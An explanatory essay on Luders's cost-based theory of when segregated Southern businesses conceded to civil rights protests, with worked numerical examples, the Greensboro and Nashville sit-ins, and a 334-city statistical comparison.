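# When businesses give in to social movements: disruption costs and concession costs

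## The two costs and the rule that connects them

In the 1950s and early 1960s, the American civil rights movement pressed white-owned businesses across the South to stop segregating Black customers. Some gave in and others refused, often in the same city and under pressure from the same protesters. Wright (2015), in *The Regional Economic Impact of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, quotes a Justice Department memo from late 1963 that described a "curious patchwork pattern" in which theaters and most lunch counters had integrated but restaurants and drive-ins had not. Ivan Allen, the mayor of Atlanta, met with hotel and restaurant owners over three or four years and recalled that every agreement left them split.

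Joseph Luders, a political scientist, proposed that this pattern arose from differences in what each business stood to lose. Both protests and concessions hurt some firms far more than others, and in his account each firm weighs the loss from a protest against the loss from granting the demand. Neither white racial attitudes nor the strength of the local movement can explain the pattern alone, because the owners of the lunch counter and the drive-in lived in the same society and faced the same movement.

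### Segregated businesses and the protests against them

The businesses were public accommodations, which the American Bar Foundation (2023) describes as private businesses that serve the general public, such as lunch counters, restaurants, hotels and theaters. Congress banned racial discrimination in these places in 1875. According to Cook, Jones and colleagues in *The Evolution of Access to Public Accommodations in the United States*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1883, ruling that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection gave Congress no authority over private firms. Southern states then wrote segregation into law, but most of those laws were gone by the 1960s because federal courts had consistently ruled against state-enforced segregation. *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) reports that the segregation remaining at lunch counters was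 mostly custom, and that national chains defended complying with it as being a "good neighbor."

This matters for Luders's argument, which depends on owners having a choice. White owners believed they had one. *Civil Rights in America* (Salvatore, Garcia and colleagues, 2004) describes the conflict as one between minorities who claimed the right to pay for goods and services and owners who claimed the right to serve whom they chose. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 settled it by outlawing discrimination in hotels, restaurants, theaters and similar businesses. Until then, a department store could sell goods to Black shoppers but refuse to seat them at its lunch counter.

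Protesters had two main ways of making that policy expensive. In a boycott, customers stop buying from a firm until it changes. In a sit-in, protesters occupy the space that the firm closes to them and wait for service. The Economic Policy Institute describes the difference as one between buying power and physical presence. The best-known early boycott began in 1955 against the segregated buses of Montgomery, Alabama. Civil rights activists from the Congress of Racial Equality and the NAACP had developed the sit-in during the 1940s and 1950s, mostly in the North and the border states. It became widespread in the South after February 1, 1960, when four Black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, bought goods in a store and were then refused service at its lunch counter. Campaigns usually combined the two methods and added picket lines and marches.

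The historian Kevin Young (2024) argues that this economic damage decided the matter. In his account, boycotts in Montgomery, Birmingham and many smaller places inflicted major costs on white business owners and forced them to support integration. He disputes the common view that the movement won because violence against peaceful protesters turned white opinion in its favor. Young may well be right about the pressure, but damage alone does not explain the patchwork, because some owners took losses and still refused. To explain that, we also need to know what they thought they would lose by agreeing.

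### What counts under each cost

The disruption cost is what a firm loses, or expects to lose, through the movement's actions if the firm holds out. It includes sales lost to a boycott, meals that a restaurant cannot serve while protesters fill its seats, and the trade of uninvolved shoppers who would rather not cross a picket line. It also includes damage to the firm's reputation, even in places far from the protest. Summarizing Luders's theory in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, Turner and De Fazio include losses that the movement causes indirectly and treat the total as a measure of the movement's leverage over its target.

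Luders defines the concession cost, in a passage that Turner and De Fazio quote, as the "actual or anticipated losses resulting from acceding to movement demands." A Southern lunch counter mainly risked losing white customers, who might take their business elsewhere. Segregationists could also retaliate, including by organizing boycotts of their own. Some demands also raise a firm's running expenses. Southern employers kept separate job ladders for Black and white workers, and Wright notes that Black wages typically peaked about where white wages began, so granting equal pay and promotion would have raised the wage bill.

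The loss of a white customer can be part of either the disruption cost or the concession cost, depending on which decision by the owner would cause it. If she stays away because of pickets at the door, the lost trade is part of the disruption cost, and it should come back when the pickets leave. If she stays away because Black customers now sit at the counter, it is part of the concession cost.

Owners gave this reasoning when they explained their decisions. In late 1959, before the sit-ins, the activist James Lawson and others asked two Nashville department store owners, Fred Harvey and John Sloan, to begin serving Black customers. Both declined, saying they would lose more business than they would gain. Nobody was disrupting their stores yet, so all they stood to gain was some extra lunch sales. Wright takes such answers largely at face value and calls the owners' opposition fundamentally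 economic, though he grants that their racial attitudes played a part. But an owner who disliked integration for its own sake would have had every reason to give the same answer, which makes it hard to infer motives from public statements.

### The rule

Put the two costs together and the rule is short. A firm concedes when

expected disruption cost > expected concession cost

and holds out when the inequality runs the other way. Biggs and Andrews give it in words: protesters must make the costs of disruption outweigh the costs of concession.

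The inequality follows from comparing the firm's profit if it holds out with its profit if it concedes. Let P be the firm's profit without any protest, D the disruption cost and C the concession cost. The firm makes P − D if it holds out and P − C if it concedes, so conceding is more profitable exactly when D is larger than C. This condition doesn't depend on P, so a rich firm is no more likely to hold out than a poor one with the same two costs (a firm close to bankruptcy might be an exception).

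That subtraction depends on two assumptions. The first is that the protest ends when the firm concedes. If the pickets would continue in support of a further demand, the left-hand side should include only the part of the disruption that the concession removes. The second is that C, the concession cost, is a net figure, with new revenue from Black diners subtracted from the revenue lost from white diners. If the new revenue is large enough, C is negative and the firm would profit from granting the demand even without a protest.

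Under this rule, a small disruption cost (D) is enough if the concession cost is smaller still, and a large one can fail if the concession cost is larger. Some scholars doubt that protest achieves much because the costs it imposes on its targets are trivial compared with everything else that influences them. They may often be right that D is small, but it does not follow that protest must fail. A movement can improve its chances by raising the disruption cost or by lowering the concession cost, and the second approach gets less attention than it deserves.

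### A shop with numbers

A hypothetical variety store with a whites-only lunch counter sells $10,000 of goods a week, $2,500 to Black shoppers and $7,500 to white shoppers. It keeps 40 cents of each dollar after paying for the goods. Students sit in at the counter and call a boycott. Each week, the store loses $2,000 in sales to Black shoppers, $1,000 in lunches it can no longer serve and $500 in sales to white shoppers who avoid the commotion. These lost sales total $3,500 a week, which reduces earnings by $1,400. The owner thinks the students will tire after ten weeks, so he estimates the disruption cost at $14,000.

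If he integrates the counter, he expects to lose a fifth of his white trade for a year. That would reduce his sales by $1,500 a week and his earnings by $600 a week, or $31,200 in earnings over 52 weeks. For simplicity, this example assumes he expects no new lunch trade from Black customers. He refuses because the $14,000 disruption cost is less than the $31,200 concession cost.

Now suppose the protest continues until he believes it will last another thirty weeks. He then faces a disruption cost of $42,000 and should concede. Alternatively, suppose a similar store in the next town integrates and loses only a twentieth of its white trade. If he expects the same loss, his concession cost drops to $7,800, and he should concede even to the ten-week protest. His forecast changes in both cases even though the movement has not grown.

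Money the store has already lost does not count in the calculation, because no decision can recover it. Yet Wright reports that Southern businesses gave way only after heavy losses from years of protest. Most likely, past losses taught owners what to expect. White business and political leaders at first thought the sit-ins would die out, but by May 1960 one store manager quoted by Biggs and Andrews could see no end to them.

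### Forecasts, and who makes them

A firm's leaders have to estimate both costs, and their estimates can be badly wrong. Wright, in *Southern Business and Public Accommodations*, treats merchants' resistance to desegregation as a paradox of this kind. Downtown merchants believed that segregation maximized their profits and feared that an influx of Black customers would drive away richer white ones. The owner of a Greensboro department store predicted that integration would turn his part of the city into "a kind of ghetto." When stores did integrate, the white reaction in most cases was much milder than the merchants had feared, and desegregation proved good for business. Firms had therefore endured months of disruption to avoid a concession cost that, on this evidence, was close to zero or negative.

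The merchants' fears were somewhat less foolish than this suggests. Those who reported their relief had settled, and they may well have been the ones with least to fear. Cook and colleagues studied the *Green Books*, travel guides that listed businesses where Black motorists could expect service. They compared counties that lost more white men in the Second World War with counties that lost fewer, since those deaths changed the racial make-up of the local customers for reasons that had little to do with local business. A 10 percent rise in the Black share of the population led to a rise of only 2.2 percent in the share of hotels that served Black guests, and of 0.6 percent for restaurants. Cook and colleagues conclude that white customers' preference for segregation was strong and that competition would not easily have ended segregation. They also cite work by the economists Ricard Gil and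 Justin Marion, who found that cinemas in Washington, DC, earned less after the city began to enforce a ban on segregation in 1953. Some owners were therefore right to fear a loss, but many others overestimated how much they would lose.

Luders's rule depends on the owner's estimate of the costs, because the owner acts on that estimate. Anyone testing the rule needs evidence of the estimate besides the decision itself, since inferring an owner's fears from his decision and then using those fears to explain the decision would be circular. Luders used internal documents, interviews and newspaper reports to find out what concerned each target. In *Local Struggles*, Luders (2010) explains that targets estimate their costs partly from their own exposure to the movement's tactics and demands, and partly from what they expect third parties to do or not do. An owner has to guess whether his white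 customers will mind, and whether anyone will organize them if they do.

### From the movement to its targets

Luders set out the argument for businesses in a 2006 article in the *American Journal of Sociology* and extended it to public officials in a 2010 book, *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*. Until then, research on the results of protest had looked mostly at how many protesters there were, which tactics they chose and how radical their aims were. In *Trouble in Store* (2010), a paper on protests against new Wal-Mart stores, Ingram, Yue and Rao complained that much of the literature portrayed activists as strategic and their targets as inert. Luders thought existing studies had produced contradictory or inconclusive findings, so in his opening chapter, *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes*, he started from the simpler question of why targets give in. Others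 had noticed the gap before him, but Turner and De Fazio credit him with being the first to spell out how to analyze the target's side.

This change of focus explains how the same movement can use the same tactics against two neighboring firms and succeed against only one. It also makes whether the movement won a poor question. Luders's chapter *Patterns of Regional Change* describes movements as combining different demands and tactics, each of which imposes its own mix of the two costs. Activists in Greensboro opened the downtown lunch counters after several months of struggle. In Atlanta, they expanded Black voter registration but won only token desegregation of the public schools.

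A single firm's concession cost also depends on what protesters demand. Suppose the students at the invented store had asked for Black sales clerks on the main floor instead of seats at the counter, and the owner feared losing 30 percent of his white trade over it. His concession cost would have been $46,800. The thirty-week protest that was enough to integrate the counter would have failed, because it cost him only $42,000. Luders sorts targets into four types, according to whether each cost is high or low. Each type therefore describes a firm facing one particular demand, and the same firm can be a different type when the demand changes.

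## Four kinds of target

Turner and De Fazio's adaptation of the table in Luders's 2010 book lists a name and a predicted response for each combination of high and low costs.

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out firmly |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

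An accommodator loses a lot while the protest goes on and would lose little by conceding, so its owner is likely to settle. Greensboro's downtown stores fit this description by the summer of 1960, when several months of sit-ins ended segregated seating at their lunch counters.

A resister stands to lose little by refusing a movement's demands and a lot by agreeing to them. Public officials can be resisters too. Luders reports that voter registration drives in Greenwood, Mississippi, met with "stunning defeat." Officials there presumably saw little danger in turning away people who could not vote against them, but the white voters who kept them in office could vote them out for agreeing.

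A vacillator faces heavy losses whether it concedes or resists. Among Luders's cases, the New Orleans public schools come closest to this type. The struggle to desegregate them was long, met a large white counter-mobilization (organized action by the movement's opponents), and produced only token changes.

A conformer loses little either way, so its owner has no strong reason to act differently from the neighbors. National chains argued roughly this way before the sit-ins, when they defended segregated lunch counters as the conduct of a "good neighbor," though they may have had more at stake than they admitted. Predicting what a conformer will do requires knowing the local custom as well as the two costs, because the same store will segregate in a town where everyone segregates and integrate in a town where most stores already have.

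### One town, four businesses

Suppose Black residents of a town boycott four downtown businesses and demand that each treat all its customers alike. The variety store would have to open its lunch counter to Black customers, the department store its tearoom, and the restaurant its dining room. The furniture store would only have to take the "whites only" sign off its restroom.

Each business earns $80,000 a year and keeps 40 cents of every dollar of sales after paying for goods. All four owners expect the boycott to last 25 weeks and any white customers they lose by conceding to stay away for 50 weeks. Each dollar of weekly sales lost to the boycott therefore costs an owner $10 (0.40 × 25), and each dollar of weekly sales lost by conceding costs $20 (0.40 × 50).

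| Business | Weekly sales lost to boycott | Disruption cost | Weekly sales lost by conceding | Concession cost | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety store | $4,500 | $45,000 | $400 | $8,000 | Accommodator |
| Restaurant | $500 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $60,000 | Resister |
| Department store | $5,000 | $50,000 | $2,300 | $46,000 | Vacillator |
| Furniture store | $300 | $3,000 | $100 | $2,000 | Conformer |

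Luders's table gives no dollar threshold for a high cost, so the last column in this example treats a cost as high if it exceeds a quarter of the firm's annual profit, which here is $20,000. A firm's profit therefore affects where it falls in the table, although it did not matter under the simple inequality. A $20,000 loss could close a family restaurant but would barely affect a national chain, so the same two costs can put a small firm and a large one in different cells.

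Luders would expect the variety store to concede and the restaurant to hold out, as they would under the inequality. The disruption cost is slightly larger than the concession cost at the department store, by $4,000, and at the furniture store, by $1,000, so under the inequality both should concede. Luders would instead expect the department store to waver and the furniture store to keep its sign until the shops around it take theirs down.

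### Why a firm with two high costs wavers

Part of the reason is that both costs are forecasts. If the department store's owner decides the boycott will be a tenth shorter than he thought, his disruption cost drops to $45,000 and conceding becomes the worse choice. A rumor could change his estimate that much, and the next week's sales could reverse the change.

Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because the furniture store's owner faces an equally close decision and nobody expects him to struggle over a restroom sign. The department store's owner has far more to gain from finding a way to reduce both costs. If he opens the basement snack bar to everyone but keeps the tearoom white, he loses $6,000 in white trade. If half the boycotters then come back, the boycott costs him $25,000 instead of $50,000. His total loss is $31,000, less than he would lose by holding out ($50,000) or conceding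 in full ($46,000).

More generally, let D be the disruption cost and C the concession cost, as before. A half measure that costs T and leaves a fraction r of the disruption in place is the owner's best choice when

T + rD < the smaller of C and D

A half measure can therefore never save a target more than the smaller of its two costs. That cost is large for a vacillator, but every other type has at least one small cost and so can save little. The variety store's owner, for example, would be foolish to spend weeks on a compromise when he could end the dispute for $8,000.

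Repression can also cut the owner's disruption cost without his granting anything, if the police arrest the pickets and frightened shoppers return. Neither repression nor a token concession is sure to last. Boycotters may see the snack bar as a dodge and stay away, so that the owner has spent $6,000 for nothing and may call the police. Arrests may bring out larger crowds and lead him to resume talks. An owner who tries token concessions, talks and repression in turn therefore isn't necessarily confused or weak. The Northern Irish government that Turner and De Fazio studied similarly combined limited reforms with bans on marches.

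The prediction is richer than the inequality but vaguer. Almost any response between full surrender and flat refusal counts as vacillation, and Luders's table doesn't show when the vacillation will end. The prediction also works badly when one cost is much higher than the other. A store with a disruption cost of $200,000 and a concession cost of $46,000 counts as a vacillator because both costs are high, but its owner seems unlikely to waver for long. The inequality is probably the better guide in such cases, and the table is probably better when two high costs are close together.

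### How a target changes type

A target's type can change during a campaign because either cost can change. Protesters have most control over the disruption cost. Suppose students begin to fill the restaurant's tables, and its owner now expects to lose $4,000 a week instead of $500. His disruption cost rises to $40,000. This is still below his concession cost of $60,000, so under the inequality he should keep refusing. But the restaurant has become a vacillator, and its owner, who refused to meet anyone in the spring, may now offer talks.

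Costs can also fall. If the variety store's owner comes to think the boycott will collapse within four weeks, his disruption cost drops to $7,200. His store is then a conformer, and in a segregated town he will keep the lunch counter segregated.

The concession cost falls when the movement's opponents turn out weaker than the owner feared. Luders (2012), in *Civil Rights and Reactive Countermobilization*, notes that organized segregationists often complained that other white Southerners would not rally to defend segregation. He thinks any explanation of the movement's victories should begin with the strengths and weaknesses of this resistance. If the department store's owner learns that integrating the tearoom would lose him $700 a week in white trade rather than $2,300, his concession cost drops to $14,000. The store becomes an accommodator even though the boycott has not changed.

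Protesters can get a similar result by asking for less. If they demand only desegregating the snack bar, the department store's concession cost is $6,000 and its owner should agree at once. He makes the same change as when he offered it on his own initiative, but this time the movement has promised to end the boycott in return, so he gets full relief. The drawback is that the tearoom stays whites-only, and the movement has to start again if it wants more.

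Third parties can change either cost. Southern police often lowered the disruption cost. Luders (2010), in *Countermovements, the State, and the Intensity of Racial Contention in the American South*, describes police who harassed, arrested and assaulted demonstrators, and state governments that prosecuted civil rights organizations. A merchant had less to lose by waiting when the people picketing his store were in jail. The federal government could instead push businesses toward concession, as when the Kennedy administration pressed the executives of national companies to desegregate voluntarily. Andrews and Gaby (2015), in *Local Protest and Federal Policy*, argue that local protests, most of them aimed at businesses, had helped move the administration away from its timid and gradual approach, which means the movement had helped create some of the outside pressure on its targets.

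Firms that change type are easier to find in a long and volatile conflict. In *Adapting During Unrest*, Sindila and Zhan followed multinational companies through the 2019 Hong Kong protests, when firms faced pressure from both the protesters and mainland China. Maxim's, a catering group that runs Hong Kong's Starbucks cafés, angered people on both sides and at first wavered, as expected of a firm with high disruption and concession costs. Cathay Pacific, the leading local airline, initially avoided condemning employees who joined the protests. A harsh government response then raised the cost of that tolerance, and the airline began to vacillate amid new regulations and staff dismissals.

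Sindila and Zhan describe Cathay's change as a move from conformer to vacillator. In Luders's table, that move requires both costs to rise, but the rise they point to is in the concession cost, which by itself would turn a conformer into a resister. If the protests already threatened the airline with serious losses, Luders would have called it an accommodator at the start. Its later wavering would then fit the table, because its disruption cost stayed high and its concession cost became high too.

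### One firm, several demands

The department store was a vacillator when protesters asked for the tearoom and an accommodator when they asked for the snack bar. A third demand could make it a resister. Suppose the movement wants Black sales clerks on the main floor, and the owner expects to lose $3,000 a week in white trade if he hires them, for a concession cost of $60,000. Suppose also that he expects a boycott to reduce his sales by only $1,500 a week, because fewer shoppers would keep it up for a handful of jobs. His disruption cost is low, at $15,000, so he should refuse.

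Suppose protesters present the owner with all three demands together and threaten a separate boycott over each one he refuses. He opens the snack bar, bargains over the tearoom and will not discuss the clerks. He is undecided only about the tearoom, but a newspaper might well report that he was vacillating. Anyone who treats a movement's demands as a single demand will therefore count too many targets as vacillators. Turner and De Fazio avoided this by considering separately what housing reform and voting reform would cost the Northern Irish government.

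### Placing a target before it decides

The costs were stated for businesses in the invented town, but they aren't for real ones, and classifying a target by its behavior predicts nothing. Greenwood's officials held out, as the theory expects of resisters, but they might have done so from conviction, regardless of the costs.

The Hong Kong study shows how easily the types can be misapplied. Sindila and Zhan class international hotels as accommodators and major banks as resisters, though both avoided taking a clear political stance. Differences in cost might justify the two labels, but Luders would then predict different behavior, and the firms behaved in much the same way. Part of the problem is that Sindila and Zhan define the types partly by motive and conduct. Their resister, for instance, is a firm that puts its principles ahead of immediate economic considerations. Luders defines a resister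 by its costs and uses them to explain why it refuses.

Results can also mislead. The public schools of Atlanta and New Orleans both ended up with token desegregation, but Luders reports that activists won it with relative ease in Atlanta and only after a long fight in New Orleans. Someone who looked only at the final outcome would probably classify both school systems as the same type.

A researcher can start by comparing a store's weekly sales with those from the same weeks a year earlier, which gives a fair idea of what a boycott is costing. Sales records indicate much less about how long the owner expects the boycott to last, and they don't directly measure the concession cost, because he has not conceded yet. To estimate that cost, the researcher needs to know what consequences of conceding the owner feared at the time.

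Some owners said so openly. According to Logan's *Competition and Discrimination in Public Accommodations*, part of the fear was that white shoppers would switch to competitors who still discriminated, so an owner's concession cost depended on whether nearby stores also stopped discriminating.

Public statements should be discounted somewhat, however, because an owner in a dispute has good reason to exaggerate what a concession would cost him and to play down how much the boycott is hurting his sales. He has less reason to mislead his own bank or head office, so internal papers are better evidence. Turner and De Fazio relied on this kind of evidence for Northern Ireland, where cabinet minutes and private letters recorded what ministers feared from each side.

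The date of the evidence matters as much as its source. Wright found that desegregation was good for business, so a researcher who estimated concession costs from sales after integration would classify many stubborn merchants as accommodators or conformers. The researcher should also fix the line between high and low costs before looking at what each owner did.

Luders chose cases in which targets and third parties, including both public officials and businesses, faced costs of different sizes, so that he could check whether their responses varied as he predicted. Detailed cases can show a particular target weighing its costs, but he acknowledges that they are less useful for judging how widely the relationship holds.

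## The lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960

Two kinds of evidence from the 1960 sit-ins bear on Luders's argument. Local accounts record what the protests cost a few stores and when their managers gave in. For the region as a whole, Biggs and Andrews compared 334 cities to test whether protest changed the odds of desegregation. The argument needs both because a single store can show how the pressure worked but not how often it worked.

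### How a sit-in cost a store money

A lunch counter made its money on quick turnover. Civil Rights Movement Archive's *Civil Rights Movement History 1960* compares these counters to today's fast-food outlets and puts a cheeseburger, fries and a Coke at 60 cents. Students who took the stools, ordered and waited for hours kept out people who would have bought lunch, without blocking the door or breaking anything. Alston's *Greensboro Sit-Ins at Woolworth's, February-July 1960* reports that by the third day in Greensboro, students held 63 of the 65 seats at the counter of Woolworth's, a national chain of variety stores. A manager who would not serve them could leave them sitting or close the counter, but he sold almost no lunches either way.

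A boycott spread the losses from the lunch counter to the rest of the store. In Pine Bluff, Arkansas, the NAACP watched three stores for nine hours and announced the results on April 2. The Southern Regional Council, which promoted interracial cooperation, reported in its bulletin *Student Protest Movement* (1960) that the NAACP counted 34 Black customers in Woolworth's, 72 in Newberry's and 2,085 in Kress. Boycotters had left Kress alone because it had no lunch counter. The NAACP had a stake in the boycott, and some of the customers at Kress had presumably switched from the other two stores, but the gap is still very large. The Council itself described the effectiveness of boycotts in general as disputed.

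White shoppers added to the loss, whatever they thought of segregation. EBSCO's *Greensboro Sit-Ins* reports that many stayed away to avoid trouble downtown.

A chain could also lose trade far from the South. By mid-February, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) was picketing a New York store in support of the Greensboro students (Stengren, 1960, *Equality Is Goal of Race Congress*). A month later, the Daily Defender (1960) showed picketers from a lunch-hour protest by more than 1,000 union workers outside three of Woolworth's largest Manhattan stores. Students also picketed the company's annual meeting in Watertown, New York. Time magazine reported that Barbara Broxton, a 20-year-old Florida student who had left jail two weeks earlier, was one of the first people to speak against company policy there.

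Woolworth's followed local custom, so its Northern lunch counters already served Black customers. Picketers at the Northern stores wanted the company to make its Southern branches do the same. The chain faced unusually unequal risks, because refusing endangered sales across the country, while any white customers who objected to integration would mostly be in the South. It is unclear how much the Northern pickets cost Woolworth's.

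### Greensboro

When the four students sat down on February 1, the store manager, Clarence Harris, told his staff to ignore them in the hope that they would get bored. American Heritage's *1960 Twenty-five Years Ago* (1985) quotes him telling a reporter, "They can just sit there. It's nothing to me." He was in effect predicting that the sit-in would have no disruption cost. By Friday, more than 300 students were protesting and the sit-in had spread to the nearby Kress store.

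The students paused the sit-ins on February 20 while a committee led by city councilman Ed Zane looked for a settlement. The committee proposed that stores open to all customers integrate about two-thirds of their lunch facilities and reserve the rest for whites. The merchants refused, saying they wanted the same rules as restaurants. They may also have doubted that partial integration would end the protest, since some student leaders denied having agreed to the plan. Sit-ins resumed on April 1, Woolworth's closed its counter again on April 5, and up to 1,200 students picketed downtown businesses.

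That same month, Woolworth's regional office ordered Harris to integrate the counter but let him choose the date. He waited until July 25, two months after the chain's Winston-Salem branch had done so. Meanwhile, his salary was falling with the store's results, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, and NCpedia reports that by June he feared for his job. The first Black people to eat at the counter were three of the store's employees.

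Most of the college students had gone home by then, although high school students kept up the protest. Luders's rule explains this timing only if Harris was looking ahead to September, when the college students would return. Conceding in summer was also less likely to upset white diners, because few Black diners were likely to come and there would be little press coverage.

Object of History's *Segregation is Wrong* puts the store's lost sales for 1960 at $200,000, about $2.1 million in 2024 dollars. Sales fell by 20 percent and profits by 50 percent. Profits fell faster because a store's rent and most of its wages stay the same when sales drop. NCpedia gives 50 percent as the fall in sales, but this is probably the profit figure mislabeled.

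Harris estimated that Black customers provided only 5 percent of his trade, which allows a rough breakdown of the loss. If $200,000 was 20 percent of normal sales, normal sales were about $1 million, and the store lost at most about $50,000 from Black customers staying away. Students filled the lunch counter or the store kept it closed on roughly 110 shopping days. If the counter sold nothing on those days, and each of its 65 seats normally sold ten 60-cent meals a day, the store lost about $43,000 in lunch sales. The remaining loss of more than $100,000, over half the total, must have come mostly from white shoppers who stayed away.

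The division depends heavily on Harris's figure of 5 percent for Black customers' share of his trade, and he had a motive to keep that number low. He argued that the people who really wanted Woolworth's integrated had never shopped there. If the share was 15 percent, the boycott by Black customers alone could have cost $150,000. With either figure, the protest cost the store far more than the price of the lunches.

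### Nashville

Nashville's students had trained in nonviolent tactics since the fall of 1959 and had already tested the department stores owned by Harvey and Sloan, who had turned down Lawson. On February 13, more than 100 of them sat down at Kress, Woolworth's and McClellan's. The managers closed the counters within about two hours. Two days later, the city's Black ministers voted to support the students, and a boycott of downtown merchants followed. Over the next three months, the students also targeted a drugstore, another variety store, two bus terminals and the two department stores.

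On February 27, white men attacked the students at the counters. According to the Tennessee Historical Commission's *Commemorating Nashville's African American Community of the 1960s*, the police arrested 81 protesters and none of the attackers. The arrests seem to have strengthened the protest. Tennessee State University's *Nashville Sit-Ins (1959-1961)* reports that the Black community supported the students with lawyers and bail money, and that the convicted students went to jail rather than pay their fines.

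A mayor's committee proposed on April 5 that each store divide its counter into a white section and an integrated one for a 90-day trial. The students rejected the plan because it carried "the same stigma," and the merchants seemed to dislike it too. By then the boycott had reached the Easter shopping season. The Historical Commission writes of "unprecedented commercial losses" but gives no figure, so there is no estimate for Nashville as precise as the one for Greensboro. A film described in 16mm Filmography's *Sit In, Part 2* shows nearly empty downtown streets and store managers explaining how the boycott had affected them.

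On April 19, a bomb destroyed the home of Z. Alexander Looby, the students' lawyer. Thousands of people marched to City Hall, where Mayor Ben West told student leader Diane Nash that he thought the counters should desegregate. BlackPast's *Nashville Sit-Ins (1960)* (2016) reports that merchants and protest leaders reached an agreement in the first week of May after weeks of secret negotiations. Six stores desegregated their counters together on May 10.

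Easter losses, the bombing and the mayor's statement all came within a few weeks of the settlement, so we cannot tell from the Nashville case which of them persuaded the merchants. If the secret talks did take several weeks, they probably began before or very soon after the bombing, which would favor the boycott as the explanation. Luders's rule would also fit if the mayor's statement persuaded them, because it gave them political cover and so may have lowered their concession cost. Since the rule is consistent with all of these causes, the Nashville settlement supports it only modestly.

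The sit-ins went differently in other cities. In Richmond, Virginia, the chain and department stores held out for most of a year but had agreed to desegregate by January 1961, after heavy losses in the Christmas season. In Tallahassee, Florida, a boycott of the downtown chains lasted more than a year and achieved little.

### Why chains and department stores were exposed

Joseph McNeil, one of the four Greensboro students, recalled that Woolworth's seemed a logical choice because it was national and they hoped for sympathy from both inside and outside the South. The company had 2,130 stores, compared with 272 for Kress, so a supporter in almost any large city could find one to picket. Locally owned department stores were not exposed to nationwide picketing, but they and the chains shared a more basic weakness. Both depended on Black shoppers for sales of clothes and household goods, so a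 dispute over a cheap lunch put all of that trade at risk.

When the variety-store merchants asked to be treated like restaurants, an editorial in the *Greensboro Daily News* said they were vulnerable because they sold to everyone at nine counters and then insisted on "denying service at the tenth." A whites-only restaurant had no Black customers to lose, so a sit-in could cost it only white trade. Greensboro's restaurant, theater and motel owners regarded the 1960 protests as the variety stores' problem, and activists had to start a new campaign against those businesses in 1963.

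The order in which businesses desegregated across the South fits this explanation. By May 1963, the Justice Department had counted 204 cities with at least one desegregated lunch counter, 163 with a desegregated hotel or motel, 141 with a restaurant and 109 with a theater. But protesters had concentrated on lunch counters, so these totals don't separate the effect of the stores' vulnerability from the effect of being targeted more.

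### A comparison of 334 cities

Greensboro and Nashville are famous partly because protest succeeded there. Sit-ins were also more common in cities with many Black college students and in cities where fewer whites voted for strict segregationists, and stores in such places might have desegregated anyway. Biggs and Andrews set out to separate the effect of the sit-ins from the effects of local conditions.

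The study covered all 334 cities with at least 10,000 people and 1,000 nonwhite residents in the 11 states of the former Confederacy plus Kentucky, Maryland and West Virginia. Of these, 66 had a sit-in between February 1 and April 14, 1960. To identify where stores gave in, the study used CORE's lists of cities with newly desegregated lunch counters, which included 90 of the cities by the end of 1961. A separate list from the Southern Regional Council, used as a check, classified 92 percent of the cities the same way.

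They chose the April 14 cutoff so that the protest would clearly come before the outcome, and they date the first desegregation to Nashville in May. But the Council's own bulletin reports that most downtown counters in Galveston, Texas, had desegregated on April 5. Students had demonstrated there before April, so the protest still came first and the discrepancy should matter little.

Of the 66 cities with sit-ins, 41 had desegregated at least one counter by the end of 1961, or 62 percent. Only 49 of the other 268 had done so, or 18 percent. To see how much of this gap was due to the protest, Biggs and Andrews controlled for three broad groups of characteristics:

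- Movement organization: NAACP membership, its youth and college groups, the presence of CORE and of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (Martin Luther King's organization), and the number of Black college students.
- Politics: white allies, white racial organizations, recent racial violence, the vote for strict segregationists, the Black share of the city's population and a measure of racial oppression in the state.
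- The economy: jobs in retail and in large corporations, labor unions, Black residents' average and total income, and the kinds of work they did.

With these held constant, a sit-in multiplied the odds of desegregation by about five. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A city with a 20 percent chance of desegregating has odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those by five gives 5 to 4, or a chance of about 56 percent. In a city with a 1 percent chance, the same multiplier raises the chance only to about 5 percent. This helps explain why four Deep South states had no desegregated counters by the end of 1961, even though sit-ins had a large effect overall.

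Biggs and Andrews ran the analysis for three outcomes. In the table, "no clear effect" means that the estimate was not statistically significant at the usual level.

| Characteristic | End of 1960 (CORE list) | End of 1961 (CORE list) | September 1961 (Council list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit-in in the city | Odds × 5.0 | Odds × 4.8 | Odds × 6.9 |
| More sit-ins nearby | Higher odds | Higher odds | Higher odds |
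| White racial organization in the county | Odds × 0.17 | Odds × 0.24 | No clear effect |
| Higher average Black income | Higher odds | Higher odds | Higher odds |
| Higher total Black income | No clear effect | Higher odds | Higher odds |
| More jobs in retail and hospitality | No clear effect | No clear effect | Higher odds |
| More jobs in large corporations | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

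The size of the sit-in effect is less certain than its direction. Based on the standard error, the 95 percent range for the end-of-1960 estimate is about 1.5 to 16 times the odds.

The estimate holds up well when the analysis changes. When Biggs and Andrews compared cities only with others in the same state, which removes differences between states, the multiplier stayed between 4.3 and 7.7. They also repeated the analysis 334 times, leaving out a different city each time, to check that no single city explained the result. They then dropped each control variable in turn. The weakest result came from omitting the share of Black workers in skilled and semi-skilled manual jobs, which cut the end-of-1960 multiplier to 2.8, just short of statistical significance.

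The findings for nearby sit-ins and average Black income are less robust. The effect of nearby sit-ins lost statistical significance in comparisons within states, although this is a strict test because 90 percent of the variation in nearby sit-ins was between states. Average Black income lost significance in tests that left out one city at a time.

These checks can't rule out an unmeasured cause. If white merchants in some cities were unusually flexible, and students sensed this and protested there, the study would overstate the effect of the sit-ins. The controls for votes, violence and segregationist groups make this less likely to explain all of the large effect.

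### Which results fit Luders

The effect of the sit-ins is what Luders would expect, since they raised the disruption cost. White racial organizations made desegregation less likely, which also fits, because merchants feared that such groups would turn white customers against a store that conceded. The effect of Black income fits too, because richer Black communities had more trade to withdraw. Raising average Black income from $1,500 to $2,100 a year more than doubled the odds of desegregation by the end of 1960. Raising a city's total Black income from $4 million to $22 million almost quintupled the odds of desegregation by the end of 1961.

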